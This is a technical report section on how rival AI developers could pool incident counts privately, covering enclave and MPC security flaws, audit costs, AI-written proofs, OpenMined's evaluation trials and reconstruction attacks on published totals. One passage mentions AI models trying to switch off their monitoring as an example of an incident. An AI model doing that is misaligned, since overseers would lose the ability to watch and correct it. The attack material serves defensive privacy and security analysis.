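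The developers could also combine the two methods by having each MPC operator run its server inside an enclave, with one operator using Intel chips and another using AMD. An attacker would then have to get past the chips' protections as well as the separation between operators. This adds little overhead for a sum, but it does not make MPC fast enough to run a large classifier.

In another combination, each developer would keep its raw logs on its own premises and run the common classifier there in an enclave, and MPC would add up the six results. A break-in at one site would then expose only that developer's logs. But attestation would have to protect the other five developers from the machine's owner. C would have unlimited physical access to its own server, and if it extracted a key, it could forge an attestation for a classifier it had never run. Using a machine in someone else's guarded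 data center would make that much harder, but C would have to send its logs there.

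## The cost of checking the code an enclave runs

Even with a genuine attestation, the six developers would not know whether the program they had approved, or the operating system beneath it, leaks C's count of 7. Somebody has to read the code to find out, and this costs far more than running it.

### How approved code can still leak

Meta's Private Processing service summarizes WhatsApp messages with an AI model inside AMD and NVIDIA enclaves, so that Meta's own staff cannot read them. Before the launch, Meta hired outside security reviewers. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the enclave loaded a settings file after the chip had measured the enclave. A malicious Meta employee could have added a setting that made the system load extra code, which could have sent every message to another server. Users' phones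 would still have received a valid attestation.

The reviewers found a similar flaw in the tables that list a machine's hardware for its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. A hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device, and the enclave would have given that device access to its protected memory. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. In a pool of incident counts, either flaw would let the cloud company read all six counts while every developer saw the fingerprint it expected.

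Publishing the code does not guarantee that anyone will spot such a flaw. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too large for an iPhone, and each phone checks a server's software against a public log before sending anything. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the researcher Drinor describes a flaw in the program that sets up each server. The program unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside them, so an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files almost anywhere on the server. A function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty in the source code Apple had published. Drinor found the flaw in a test environment Apple provides for researchers, and received $150,000 for it.

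### Matching source code to a fingerprint

A developer that reads the source code also needs to know that the enclave will run that same code. Ordinary compiling rarely produces the byte-for-byte match this requires. In a reproducible build, the programmers specify the exact compiler and libraries, fix the file order and replace timestamps with a constant, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same fingerprint.

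It is hard to publish a whole virtual machine in a form that outsiders can rebuild from source. In the full report of Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's enclave images from public sources. Researchers can study the finished images, but without the source they have to work backward from machine code. Hess and colleagues still advised Meta to publish as much source as possible and to make the components reproducible one at a time.

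A transparency log deals with a different trick, in which the operator shows reviewers one version of the code and runs another. The log is a public list. The operator can add entries, but nobody can change or delete old ones without being noticed. Before running a version, the operator adds its fingerprint to the list, and users' software refuses any version that isn't listed. A bad version can still be listed, but its entry stays there for researchers to find.

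Logs also have weaknesses. Two teams separately reviewed Meta's service and found that entries in its log never expired. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the code with known security holes indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this. Hess and colleagues also noted that the scheme relies on a single company, Cloudflare, to keep the log honestly.

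Six developers would not need a public log among themselves, because each could approve a new fingerprint before every quarterly run. A regulator or journalist who wanted to confirm that the figure of 17 came from the approved program would still need a public record of the fingerprints the developers had approved.

### What reviews have cost

Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review its Private AI Compute service in 2025. The service lets phones hand demanding AI tasks to Google's servers and aims to keep the data as private as if it had stayed on the phone. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, divide the time as follows:

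- 21 days on the overall architecture;
- 20 days on the library that sets up encrypted, attested sessions, and on the connections between Google's servers;
- 44 days on the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the transparency log, the rules for outgoing connections and the front-end server;
- 15 days on writing and checking the public report.

The review excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps. It only lightly covered the more than 370 other services that the system may contact, and the consultants had to rely on Google's explanations of its internal tools. They reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were informational. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker overload the software, and the third could help someone work out which user had sent a request. At the time, only Google and auditors it had let into its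 systems could check the log, although Google plans to let outside experts inspect more.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk from rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose the data. That may be good enough for a phone user who already trusts Google with email, but a rival AI developer sending Google its incident count would probably want stronger protection.

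Meta paid for two reviews of its service. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks (two on design, six on infrastructure and four on code), then five engineer-days rechecking Meta's fixes. It reported 28 issues, eight of them severe. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 issues. Counting five days to a week, the two reviews took 180 person-days. Neither covered AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

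Apple's spending is harder to compare. It commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares its servers, but such an audit examines procedures more than code. It also pays outsiders who find flaws, as it paid Drinor.

Narrower reviews take less work. *Public Report* (Visinescu, 2024) describes a 10-day check of two properties of the encryption keys in a Google storage product. According to NCC Group's *Public Reports*, two consultants spent 40 person-days reviewing several small cryptography libraries in 2023.

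| Review | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Keys in Google's storage product | 10 |
| Small cryptography libraries | 40 |
| WhatsApp service, Trail of Bits | 65 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | 100 |
| WhatsApp service, NCC Group | 115 |

### An estimate for six developers

The program that adds six counts may be only a few dozen lines long, and each developer's engineers could read it in an afternoon. Most of the work is in checking the software around it. The estimate below uses figures from the reviews above and assumes an ordinary virtual machine running Linux.

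| Part | Basis for the estimate | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | The storage-key review | 10 |
| Attestation and encrypted connections | Google's session library | 20 |
| Operating system and its settings | Meta's infrastructure review | 30 |
| Cryptography libraries | The 2023 library review | 0 if already reviewed, otherwise 40 |
| Summing program | A guess | 2 |
| Rechecking fixes | Meta's fix review | 5 |
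| **Total** | | **67–107** |

At an assumed $2,500 a day, that comes to between $170,000 and $270,000. The estimate is rough because these parts came from much larger services, and a reviewer might review a simpler one faster. It also leaves out the chip's firmware, as the reviews of Google's and Meta's services did.

The developers could reduce the checking work by shrinking the trusted base, which is all the code that must work correctly for the secret to stay safe. Linux runs to tens of millions of lines, most of them for hardware this enclave would never use. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta remove unneeded parts of the operating system and keep a short list of devices the enclave may accept. A pool could go further and use a minimal operating system, or Intel's SGX, which leaves the operating system outside the enclave. If that cut the operating-system work from 30 days to 10,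 the lower total would fall to 47 days.

Leaving out features also reduces the amount of code to check. Of Trail of Bits' 28 findings, five concerned hiding which user had sent a message and five concerned the language model or its GPU. A pool of six known companies computing a sum would need neither anonymity nor a language model. The other 18 findings mostly involved attestation, the enclave's image and the log, which even the simplest pool would need in some form.

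Sending raw logs to a shared classifier would again require a model and a GPU. The review would then be more like Meta's, at 65 to 115 person-days. Even that might not be enough, because Hess and colleagues did not fully analyze the open-source software that ran Meta's models. They also found that Meta stored its models in pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The developers would therefore have to check the classifier's file format as well as its fingerprint.

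The checking has to be repeated, because any change to the software gives it a new fingerprint and could introduce a new flaw. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as Meta's system developed, and said that these could be narrower. Trail of Bits' recheck of Meta's fixes took about a twelfth as long as the original review, so four similar rechecks a year would add about 20 person-days. The developers would need to keep updating the software, because security flaws are discovered in old versions over time. But their enclave would run for only a few minutes each quarter, so they could collect the updates and review them together before each run.

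An older review of a shared platform could save some of this work. Google's Confidential Space lets several parties run an agreed program in an attested enclave. Gazdag (2022) reports in *Public Report* that consultants found no vulnerabilities in the parts of the platform they examined. That result applies to the 2022 version, so the developers would need to know what Google has changed since.

### Who would pay

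If each of the six developers hired its own reviewer for the full job, together they would pay for at least 402 person-days, or about $1 million at the assumed rate. Companies that spend billions on computing could afford this. Finding the reviewers might be harder, because few firms specialize in this work and some already serve the developers' rivals. For example, NCC Group has reviewed enclave services for both Google and Meta, and a competitor of either might hesitate to rely on it.

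It would be cheaper for the developers to share one review of the operating system, libraries and connections, at about 11 person-days per developer, and have their own engineers read the summing program. They could choose the reviewer together and each receive the full report. A developer that still had doubts could pay for a second opinion, and the others would benefit from anything it found. Because each developer might be tempted to let another pay, the agreement would have to fix each one's share in advance.

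The developers would also have a better motive than most buyers of security reviews, because their own secrets would be at risk in the pool. Google and Meta commissioned reviews of their own products and had an interest in a favorable result. A regulator that wanted the figure could pay for the review instead, but firms hiding their counts from that regulator would probably want their own reviewer.

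### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification could replace part of this reading with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A small piece of software called a proof checker confirms each step. The method has taken too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, more than 40 times the effort of NCC Group's review for Google.

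AI has sharply reduced the labor of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No team of reviewers could read that much, but nobody has to, because a proof checker verifies the proofs automatically.

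Claude worked on code compiled for RISC-V chips, whereas AMD's and Intel's enclaves run x86 code. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof for x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the proof covers everything one Linux program does from start to finish. Because the proof is about the compiled program, the developers would not have to trust the compiler, and the proof would apply directly to the bytes that the chip measures.

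Such proofs would suit a group of rivals well because each developer could run the checker on its own computers. A developer that had read the specification and trusted the checker could accept a proof written by a competitor's AI. After an update, the AI could repair the proof and all six developers could check it again. In the estimate above, proofs would mainly replace the 40 days spent on cryptography libraries and some of the rechecking. The design and the operating system's settings would still need review for now.

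### What the proofs leave unproved

Reviewers still have to read the specification, which can be long. Google DeepMind's AI system proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people must take on trust. Those lines describe what the software should do and how the chip behaves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.

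A specification can also omit what matters most. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs show that programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that printed all six counts and then exited normally would meet that specification. The developers would need a stronger proof that the program looks identical from outside for any two sets of counts with the same total. For example, the real counts of 3, 0, 7, 1, 4 and 2 should be indistinguishable from 5, 5, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which also add up to 17.

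Even that statement might not cover a leak outside the program. Anderson and colleagues noted that Google's service did not pad its messages, so an eavesdropper could tell how long each one was. If a developer encrypted its count as plain digits, the message for a count of 12 would be slightly longer than the message for a count of 7. The developers could prevent this by making every message the same length, but they would not learn that they needed to from a proof about the enclave's program.

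Proofs also depend on the software beneath them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes running many test inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program relied. An enclave relies on more unproved supporting code than most software does, and its host may be hostile. Anthropic and Theorem assumed a standard model of Linux, but a cloud company attacking the pool could give the operating system false hardware tables like those Trail of Bits warned Meta about.

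## OpenMined's trials with governments and AI developers

OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, builds free software called PySyft that helps developers agree on which program to run before they review it. MPC and enclaves control who can see the data during a calculation, while PySyft handles the proposals, approvals and results around it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the core idea: a researcher remotely proposes a question, the data's owner approves it, and the researcher gets the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems.

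Suppose a researcher at a regulator wants to know how often AI models tried to switch off their monitoring. With PySyft, the work would go like this:

1. Each developer publishes mock data, an invented incident log with the same columns as its real one.
2. The researcher writes a program in Python, tests it on the mock logs and submits it, along with rules about which data it may use and who may see the result.
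3. Every developer whose data the program would use reads it and approves or rejects it.
4. If they all approve, the software runs the program on the real logs. With one owner, this happens on that owner's own server. With several, it can happen in an enclave.
5. The agreed recipients get the result and nothing else.

Mock data lets the researcher find most bugs without seeing a real record. It can't reveal problems that exist only in the real logs, such as duplicate reports of the same event, unless the developer copies them into the mock data.

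OpenMined's main trials differ in how many owners' data a single computation used and in whether that data was really secret.

| Trial | Owners per computation | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call (2023) | One | Real user and business data |
| Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (2024) | Two | Public stand-ins |
| Google DeepMind and outside evaluators (2026) | Two | A real proprietary model and unreleased test prompts |

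### Dailymotion and LinkedIn

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its members promised to examine whether recommendation algorithms steer people toward such content, but the platforms worried about privacy, security and trade secrets. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to support OpenMined in building tools for outside researchers.

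The first phase ended in November 2023. A UK government case study, *OpenMined*, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server, linking each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers submitted code to test whether the algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos, along with an explanation of their method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

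The LinkedIn data covered 70 million rankings of posts for users' feeds. Wagh and colleagues report that the researchers analyzed more than 80 million data points across the two platforms. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

Each company also set a privacy budget, a cap on how much the answers could reveal about any individual, and PySyft enforced it by adding noise to the results. This works well for hiding one user among millions, but much less well for hiding one developer among six.

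Beers and Toner say this arrangement avoided the need for extensive legal review. But according to the UK case study, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without help from OpenMined, which built it.

The trial used data from two companies but did not pool it. The researchers queried each platform separately and compared the answers. A regulator that did the same with developers A to F would get six separate answers, each linked to a named firm. The project's technical report suggested studying how content spreads between platforms as a next step.

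### Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

The 2024 trial tested whether two organizations could approve and run one computation that used secrets from both. AI companies do not want to hand over their models' weights, nor do governments that test models for dangerous biological knowledge want to hand over their questions, so OpenMined brought the weights and the questions into an enclave.

The trial used GPT-2, a public OpenAI model from 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential data. Anthropic and the institute each ran their own PySyft server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Both sides had to open their firewalls and explicitly approve the connections.

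A researcher studied the mock versions and wrote the evaluation code. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules attached to it, checked the enclave's attestation and signed off. The real files then went to the enclave over an encrypted channel, the code ran, and only the researcher who had started the job received the result. A shared log recorded every action.

Trask and colleagues timed the process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, excluding the earlier server setup, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the evaluation and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

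Beers and Toner give a different duration, writing that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. The two statements can both be true, but theirs makes the computing sound slower than it was according to the timing by the people who ran the test.

The trial exposed some information that a real evaluation would need to hide. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see how the model was built. Participants also complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

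### Gemini and the unreleased prompts

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model trained on leaked test prompts to a student who sees the exam questions in advance, since its scores are no longer a reliable measure of its abilities. Evaluators who send prompts through a company's ordinary interface have to trust the company not to keep the prompts, and a company that hands over its model has to trust the evaluators.

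The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Two organizations tested it separately:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.
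- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff could decrypt the model's responses and graded them.

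*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report, explains how the two sides were supposed to check each other's code without reading all of it. The method relies on the fact that a model's software consists of long chains of standard operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. The owner can black out trade secrets in the code. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The other side learns that the hidden code cannot transmit its data, but not what the code does.

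This check can miss a leak when the hidden code also helps produce the result, because a dishonest programmer could hide a secret in the result itself. For example, a hidden step in a pooled count could add a millionth of C's 7 to the total, and anyone who knew to look at the sixth decimal place could read the 7 there. The six developers could avoid this by banning hidden code, since a program that adds six numbers contains no trade secrets.

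Google could not fully use the approved list. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions, and rewriting it with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not check all of the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

Google also supplied much of what AVERI had to trust. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, under Google's Confidential Space software, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the operating system inside the enclave but could not reproduce its fingerprint by rebuilding it, because the build process uses private signing keys. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to see the data. In this trial, the cloud company was Google, the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts.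 Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these choices increase the trust placed in Google and plan to revisit them.

The trial protected the prompts from Google's model developers and from accidental leaks into training data, but it offered much weaker protection against Google as a whole. It was still a big improvement over sending the prompts through an ordinary interface. That level of protection may be enough for a benchmark, though a rival sending Google its incident logs would have more to lose.

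The technical report describes how the evaluations ran but does not give the model's safety scores. People from the participating organizations wrote it, and its lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, so no independent party has yet assessed the trial. The report identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main obstacles, which is consistent with the 2024 timing. It puts the expected slowdown from enclaves at less than 5%, based on a 2023 estimate from NVIDIA. Later tests of the same GPU on Google's cloud found a larger slowdown, but it would still matter far less than the time spent on legal work.

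The method also has to be scaled up before it can handle the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of linked enclaves. The 2024 trial's organizers warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak information about a model. This problem would not arise in a pool that only adds counts.

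### Work with government agencies

On March 27, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the US government, announced a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to study ways to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring how much AI improves productivity.

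That example is close to the figures that regulators want about AI research, since the companies that use AI most heavily hold the best data on how it affects their output. But the announcement does not name any developers, set a date for a trial or mention combining data from several companies.

OpenMined's project with national statistical agencies comes closer to pooling data. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is helping the agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyze their data jointly without exposing it. They describe the project in one sentence, citing a June 2024 conference talk, and do not say which data the agencies used or what they found. Even complete success would be only partial evidence that the approach would work for AI developers, because statistical agencies do not compete with one another and routinely publish totals without exposing individual records.

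Together, these projects show that two organizations can approve a joint computation on real secrets and carry it out. None of the trials combined risk data from several AI developers. Each result in the 2026 evaluations described one company's model, whereas a pool combines the same kind of secret from every participant into a result that describes all of them.

### From two owners to six

Software can already combine private answers from six contributors. Wagh and colleagues did this with six language models, each playing the part of a different organization, without sharing the models' weights or individual answers. The group scored 87.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the best single model scored 84.8%. But the organizations were hypothetical, so the experiment didn't test whether real ones, with lawyers and reasons to refuse, would take part.

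The first difference with real companies is the number of approvals needed. If each developer had a 90% chance of approving a proposal, and they decided independently, two developers would both approve it 81% of the time, but all six would approve it only 53% of the time. Revisions add to the delay, because if developer F asks for a change after A to E have signed, the program's fingerprint changes and all five have to review it again.

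Each trial involved a new computation, but a quarterly total would repeat the same one, so the developers could approve the program once and then confirm each quarter that its fingerprint hasn't changed. Their approval would have to cover the list of participants as well as the code, to prevent a second total that leaves one firm out.

OpenMined also reports that the large organizations it has worked with have conflicting trust requirements and update their software at different times. Both problems get worse as more organizations take part.

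In AVERI's case, one organization could decide to accept code it had not fully inspected. In a pool, an exception that suits Google needs the consent of five rivals. Wagh and colleagues' design lets each participant state its conditions in advance, but those conditions can clash. In their examples, one participant requires at least 100 contributors, which a pool of AI developers could never reach. Another requires manual approval of every query and a form of MPC that stays secure even if most of the servers are corrupt. If A required that form of MPC and B would accept only an enclave, the developers could run the MPC servers inside enclaves. That compromise would fail if E refused to rely on American chips at all.

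Software updates create a different kind of conflict. If the six approve one version of PySyft in March for a run in April, and a security fix comes out in between, D's internal rules might require it to install the fix within days, while C's might forbid it to run anything its reviewers have not yet seen. The developers would need to agree in advance which version each run will use, and who decides whether a newly found flaw is serious enough to postpone the run.

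With a reproducible build, a single honest participant who finds a mismatch can expose a swapped program, so a pool of six developers has six chances to catch it. Confidential Space could not offer a reproducible build in the 2026 trial, so a pool would need software that the developers can rebuild.

In the 2026 design, the party that launches and pays for the enclave has no access to the data but can switch the enclave off. If one of the six developers had that power, the others might suspect it of ending a run to avoid reporting a bad quarter. A body outside the industry would be a better host.

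### The right to refuse

Beers and Toner point out that, in all of OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the company that owned the data decided which research questions to allow. Dailymotion, for example, agreed to a study of suggestive videos but could have refused one about extremist content. Published results may therefore come mostly from questions that companies expected to be comfortable answering.

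In a pool, one reluctant developer can prevent everyone from getting the total for all six firms. The other five could still publish a useful total of their own, but the missing firm might have the most incidents, and the regulator would have no way of knowing.

Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside research, because technology can now protect them. When they wrote this, OpenMined had tested its two-owner method only on public data. The 2026 evaluations strengthen their argument when two parties are involved, though AVERI's concessions suggest that security objections can still be legitimate.

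They propose laws that would protect outside researchers from account suspensions and lawsuits for examining a company's system, and that could require companies to cooperate with important research. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that senators announced in 2021. It would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, had vetted. The foundation, rather than the companies, would decide which projects qualified.

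A similar law for AI could require developers to enter their near-miss counts into an approved computation. It would suit data that developers do not already have to report. A regulator could choose the question the computation answers, but each developer would still need the right to reject a program that leaks, because it protects its count by reviewing the code. A developer that disliked the question could then keep finding faults in the code. The law could limit this by setting a deadline for objections and naming an independent reviewer to rule on them.

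## What a published total reveals about each firm

Suppose all six developers approve the code, the calculation runs correctly without anyone seeing another developer's count, and they publish the total, 17. That total can still reveal information about a firm's count, because some readers already know part of the sum.

### Subtracting what a reader already knows

An outsider who sees the total of 17 learns only that the six developers' counts add up to 17, which leaves 26,334 possible combinations. Developer C can subtract its own 7 incidents and learn that the other five had 10 between them, which leaves 1,001 combinations. Developers that share their counts with each other can narrow the possibilities further.

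| Developers sharing their counts | Incidents among the others | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 among six | 26,334 |
| C | 10 among five | 1,001 |
| C and E | 6 among four | 84 |
| A, C and E | 3 among three | 10 |
| A, C, E and F | 1 between two | 2 |
| All but D | 1 at D | 1 |

*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) proposes measuring such leaks by entropy, or how uncertain an attacker remains about the inputs. Participants could then assess the leak before computing anything.

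One firm can learn another's count without the two colluding. An engineer who moves from E to C may remember E's figure, and a developer that buys a rival also gets the rival's records.

A published total reveals the most about each developer in quarters with few incidents. A total of zero shows that all six developers had none, and if the total is 1, the developer that had the incident knows that its five rivals had none. A pool that used California's narrow definition of a critical incident would often publish totals this small.

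Publishing the highest count as well would give every reader C's view of the data, since they could subtract the 7 from 17 themselves.

### Totals that change

Two totals that differ only by F's count reveal that count. A pool could publish such a pair by accident if A to E announced a total of 15 and then updated it to 17 after F joined. Statisticians call subtracting one total from the other a difference attack. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a health insurer answering an employer's questions about its staff. The insurer reports that 417 employees who joined before December 10 have lupus, and that 418 who joined before December 11 have it. If only one person started on December 10, the employer now knows that person's diagnosis. A rule against releasing small numbers would not have prevented this, because both totals are large.

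Running counts create the same problem, even without a carefully chosen query. If the pool raised its total each time a developer reported an incident, readers could match each increase to that week's news. Corrections are risky too. If C announced that it was reviewing its logs and the pool then changed its total from 17 to 18, C's rivals would probably guess that the extra incident was C's.

Keeping a pool's membership fixed helps prevent members from working out each other's exact values. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) considers networks in which each participant repeatedly learns the sum of its neighbors' private values. It proves that a participant with the same two or more neighbors throughout can never work out a neighbor's exact value from the sums alone, even if some values change between rounds and others do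 not. A pool of the same six developers that published one total a quarter would have this protection against any single member. It would lose the protection if a developer joined or left, or if two members who had seen totals for different groups shared them with each other.

### Several figures that fit together

Each published figure is an equation that the secret counts must satisfy. With enough equations, only one set of counts fits, and finding it is called a reconstruction attack.

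Suppose the six developers publish four ordinary statistics: the total (17), the median (2.5), the maximum (7) and a histogram with one developer at zero, three at 1–3, one at 4–6 and one at 7 or more. Ignoring which firm had which count, 163 sets of six numbers add up to 17. Only seven of those also have the right median and maximum, and only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 also fits the histogram. Each developer can then cross off its own number and try to match the other five to its rivals.

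Different groupings of firms can expose names as well as numbers. Imagine that three governments each run a pool for the developers they regulate:

- A, B and C have a total of 10.
- A, B and E have a total of 7.
- C and E have a total of 11.

Adding the totals of 10 and 11 counts C twice and A, B and E once each. Subtracting the total of 7 for A, B and E leaves 14, so C had 7 incidents and E had 4. Readers can't tell how many A and B each had, only that they had 3 between them. Dekker and colleagues use a system of the same form to show that partial information can expose some participants but not others.

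In tests on random networks where three colluding participants had 15 neighbors between them, the colluders could work out at least one neighbor's exact value 11.0% of the time. When they succeeded, they needed an average of 8.8 summations each. The summation was perfectly secure, and the colluders shared only results they were entitled to see.

A single aggregator could prevent exact reconstruction by keeping a list of every total it had released and refusing any new one that, combined with those, would let someone calculate a firm's figure. Three governments with separate pools would have no shared list, so each might publish a total that is harmless on its own without knowing about the other two totals.

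Small errors in the published figures do not reliably stop these attacks. *What is Aggregate?* explains a result that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 about a database of *n* people, each with a secret yes or no. An attacker receives approximate counts of the yeses in many groups and looks for the set of answers that best fits them. If the attacker has a count for every possible group, and each is off by at most *e*, the attacker gets at most 4*e* people wrong. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 25, that is at most 100 mistakes. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, the attacker needs only about 20 random groups per person to learn nearly everyone's answer.

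These theorems matter most for large databases. With six developers, if none had more than 20 incidents, there are about 86 million possible combinations of incident counts, and an attacker could check them all against the published figures on an ordinary laptop.

Publishing statistics other than totals would have the same problem. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) extended the method to the results of standard regressions and the error rates of classifiers. MPC can calculate how closely the developers' safeguards correlate with their incident counts, but publishing that correlation would give an attacker more equations.

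### The attack on SCRAM

Magrefty pointed out that SCRAM's encryption does not stop its totals from revealing information about a company's identity, security or losses. To demonstrate this, Magrefty used SCRAM's outputs to build a linear program, a calculation that finds values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. It revealed enough about individual participants for Magrefty to conclude in the thesis that the totals' privacy was inadequate.

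The published results of the 25-firm study show how this can happen, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand. It works because SCRAM split each of the three firms' losses equally among the controls that the firm blamed. The $15,000 attributed to multifactor authentication must therefore be one firm's equal share, and the $75,000 attributed to each of the two backup controls must be another's. The $90,000 for training is the sum of those shares, so both firms blamed training. Either of them may also have blamed skills evaluation, and the third firm's loss makes up the rest of its $325,000. Only four sets of losses fit the $580,000 total:

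| Smallest loss | Middle loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $225,000 | $325,000 |
| $45,000 | $225,000 | $310,000 |
| $30,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| $45,000 | $235,000 | $300,000 |

This assumes that SCRAM treated one firm's two incidents, which appeared as a combined amount, as one loss. If so, the largest loss was between $300,000 and $325,000, well below the $450,000 that Reynolds and colleagues assumed in building their model. SCRAM also counted how often each control failed. If skills evaluation had failed only once, only the first row would remain.

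These amounts do not identify the firms, but the firm that lost $225,000 would recognize its own loss and could narrow the other two to one of two pairs. An insurer that had paid a claim of $310,000 might be able to name the firm with the largest loss. Firms would be easier to identify in a pool of six well-known developers than in an unnamed group of 25.

### Rules that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have long published totals about companies, usually after checking each figure against disclosure rules. Most of these rules date from when offices released a limited set of printed tables. The six developers could apply the same rules, but each rule has a weakness in such a small group.

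**Minimum number of contributors.** An office might publish a figure only if at least three firms contributed to it. The total of 17 and the total of 15 without F both meet that minimum, and subtracting one from the other still reveals F's 2. Raising the minimum to six would block the smaller total, but any one developer could then stop publication by leaving. A minimum of ten would block every figure the pool could produce.

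**Dominance rules** block a total if one or two firms account for most of it. A common version, the p-percent rule, blocks a total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure to within a set percentage, such as 10%. For incidents, E could subtract its own 4 from the total of 17 to get an upper limit of 13 for C. That is 86% above C's true figure of 7, so the total passes. But the rule only covers what E could work out alone. If A, E and F shared their counts, they would get an upper limit of 8, only one more than the true figure.

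Firms differ much more in size than in incident counts. Suppose the pool also needs total usage to calculate incidents per million users. C has 800 million users, A has 60 million, E has 40 million, F has 15 million, D has 8 million and B has 2 million, for a total of 925 million. A can subtract its own 60 million and estimate C's figure at 865 million, which is only 8% too high. The rule would block the total every quarter for as long as C stayed this far ahead, so the regulator would not get the figure it needed to interpret the incident count. The refusal would also show that one developer is much larger than the rest.

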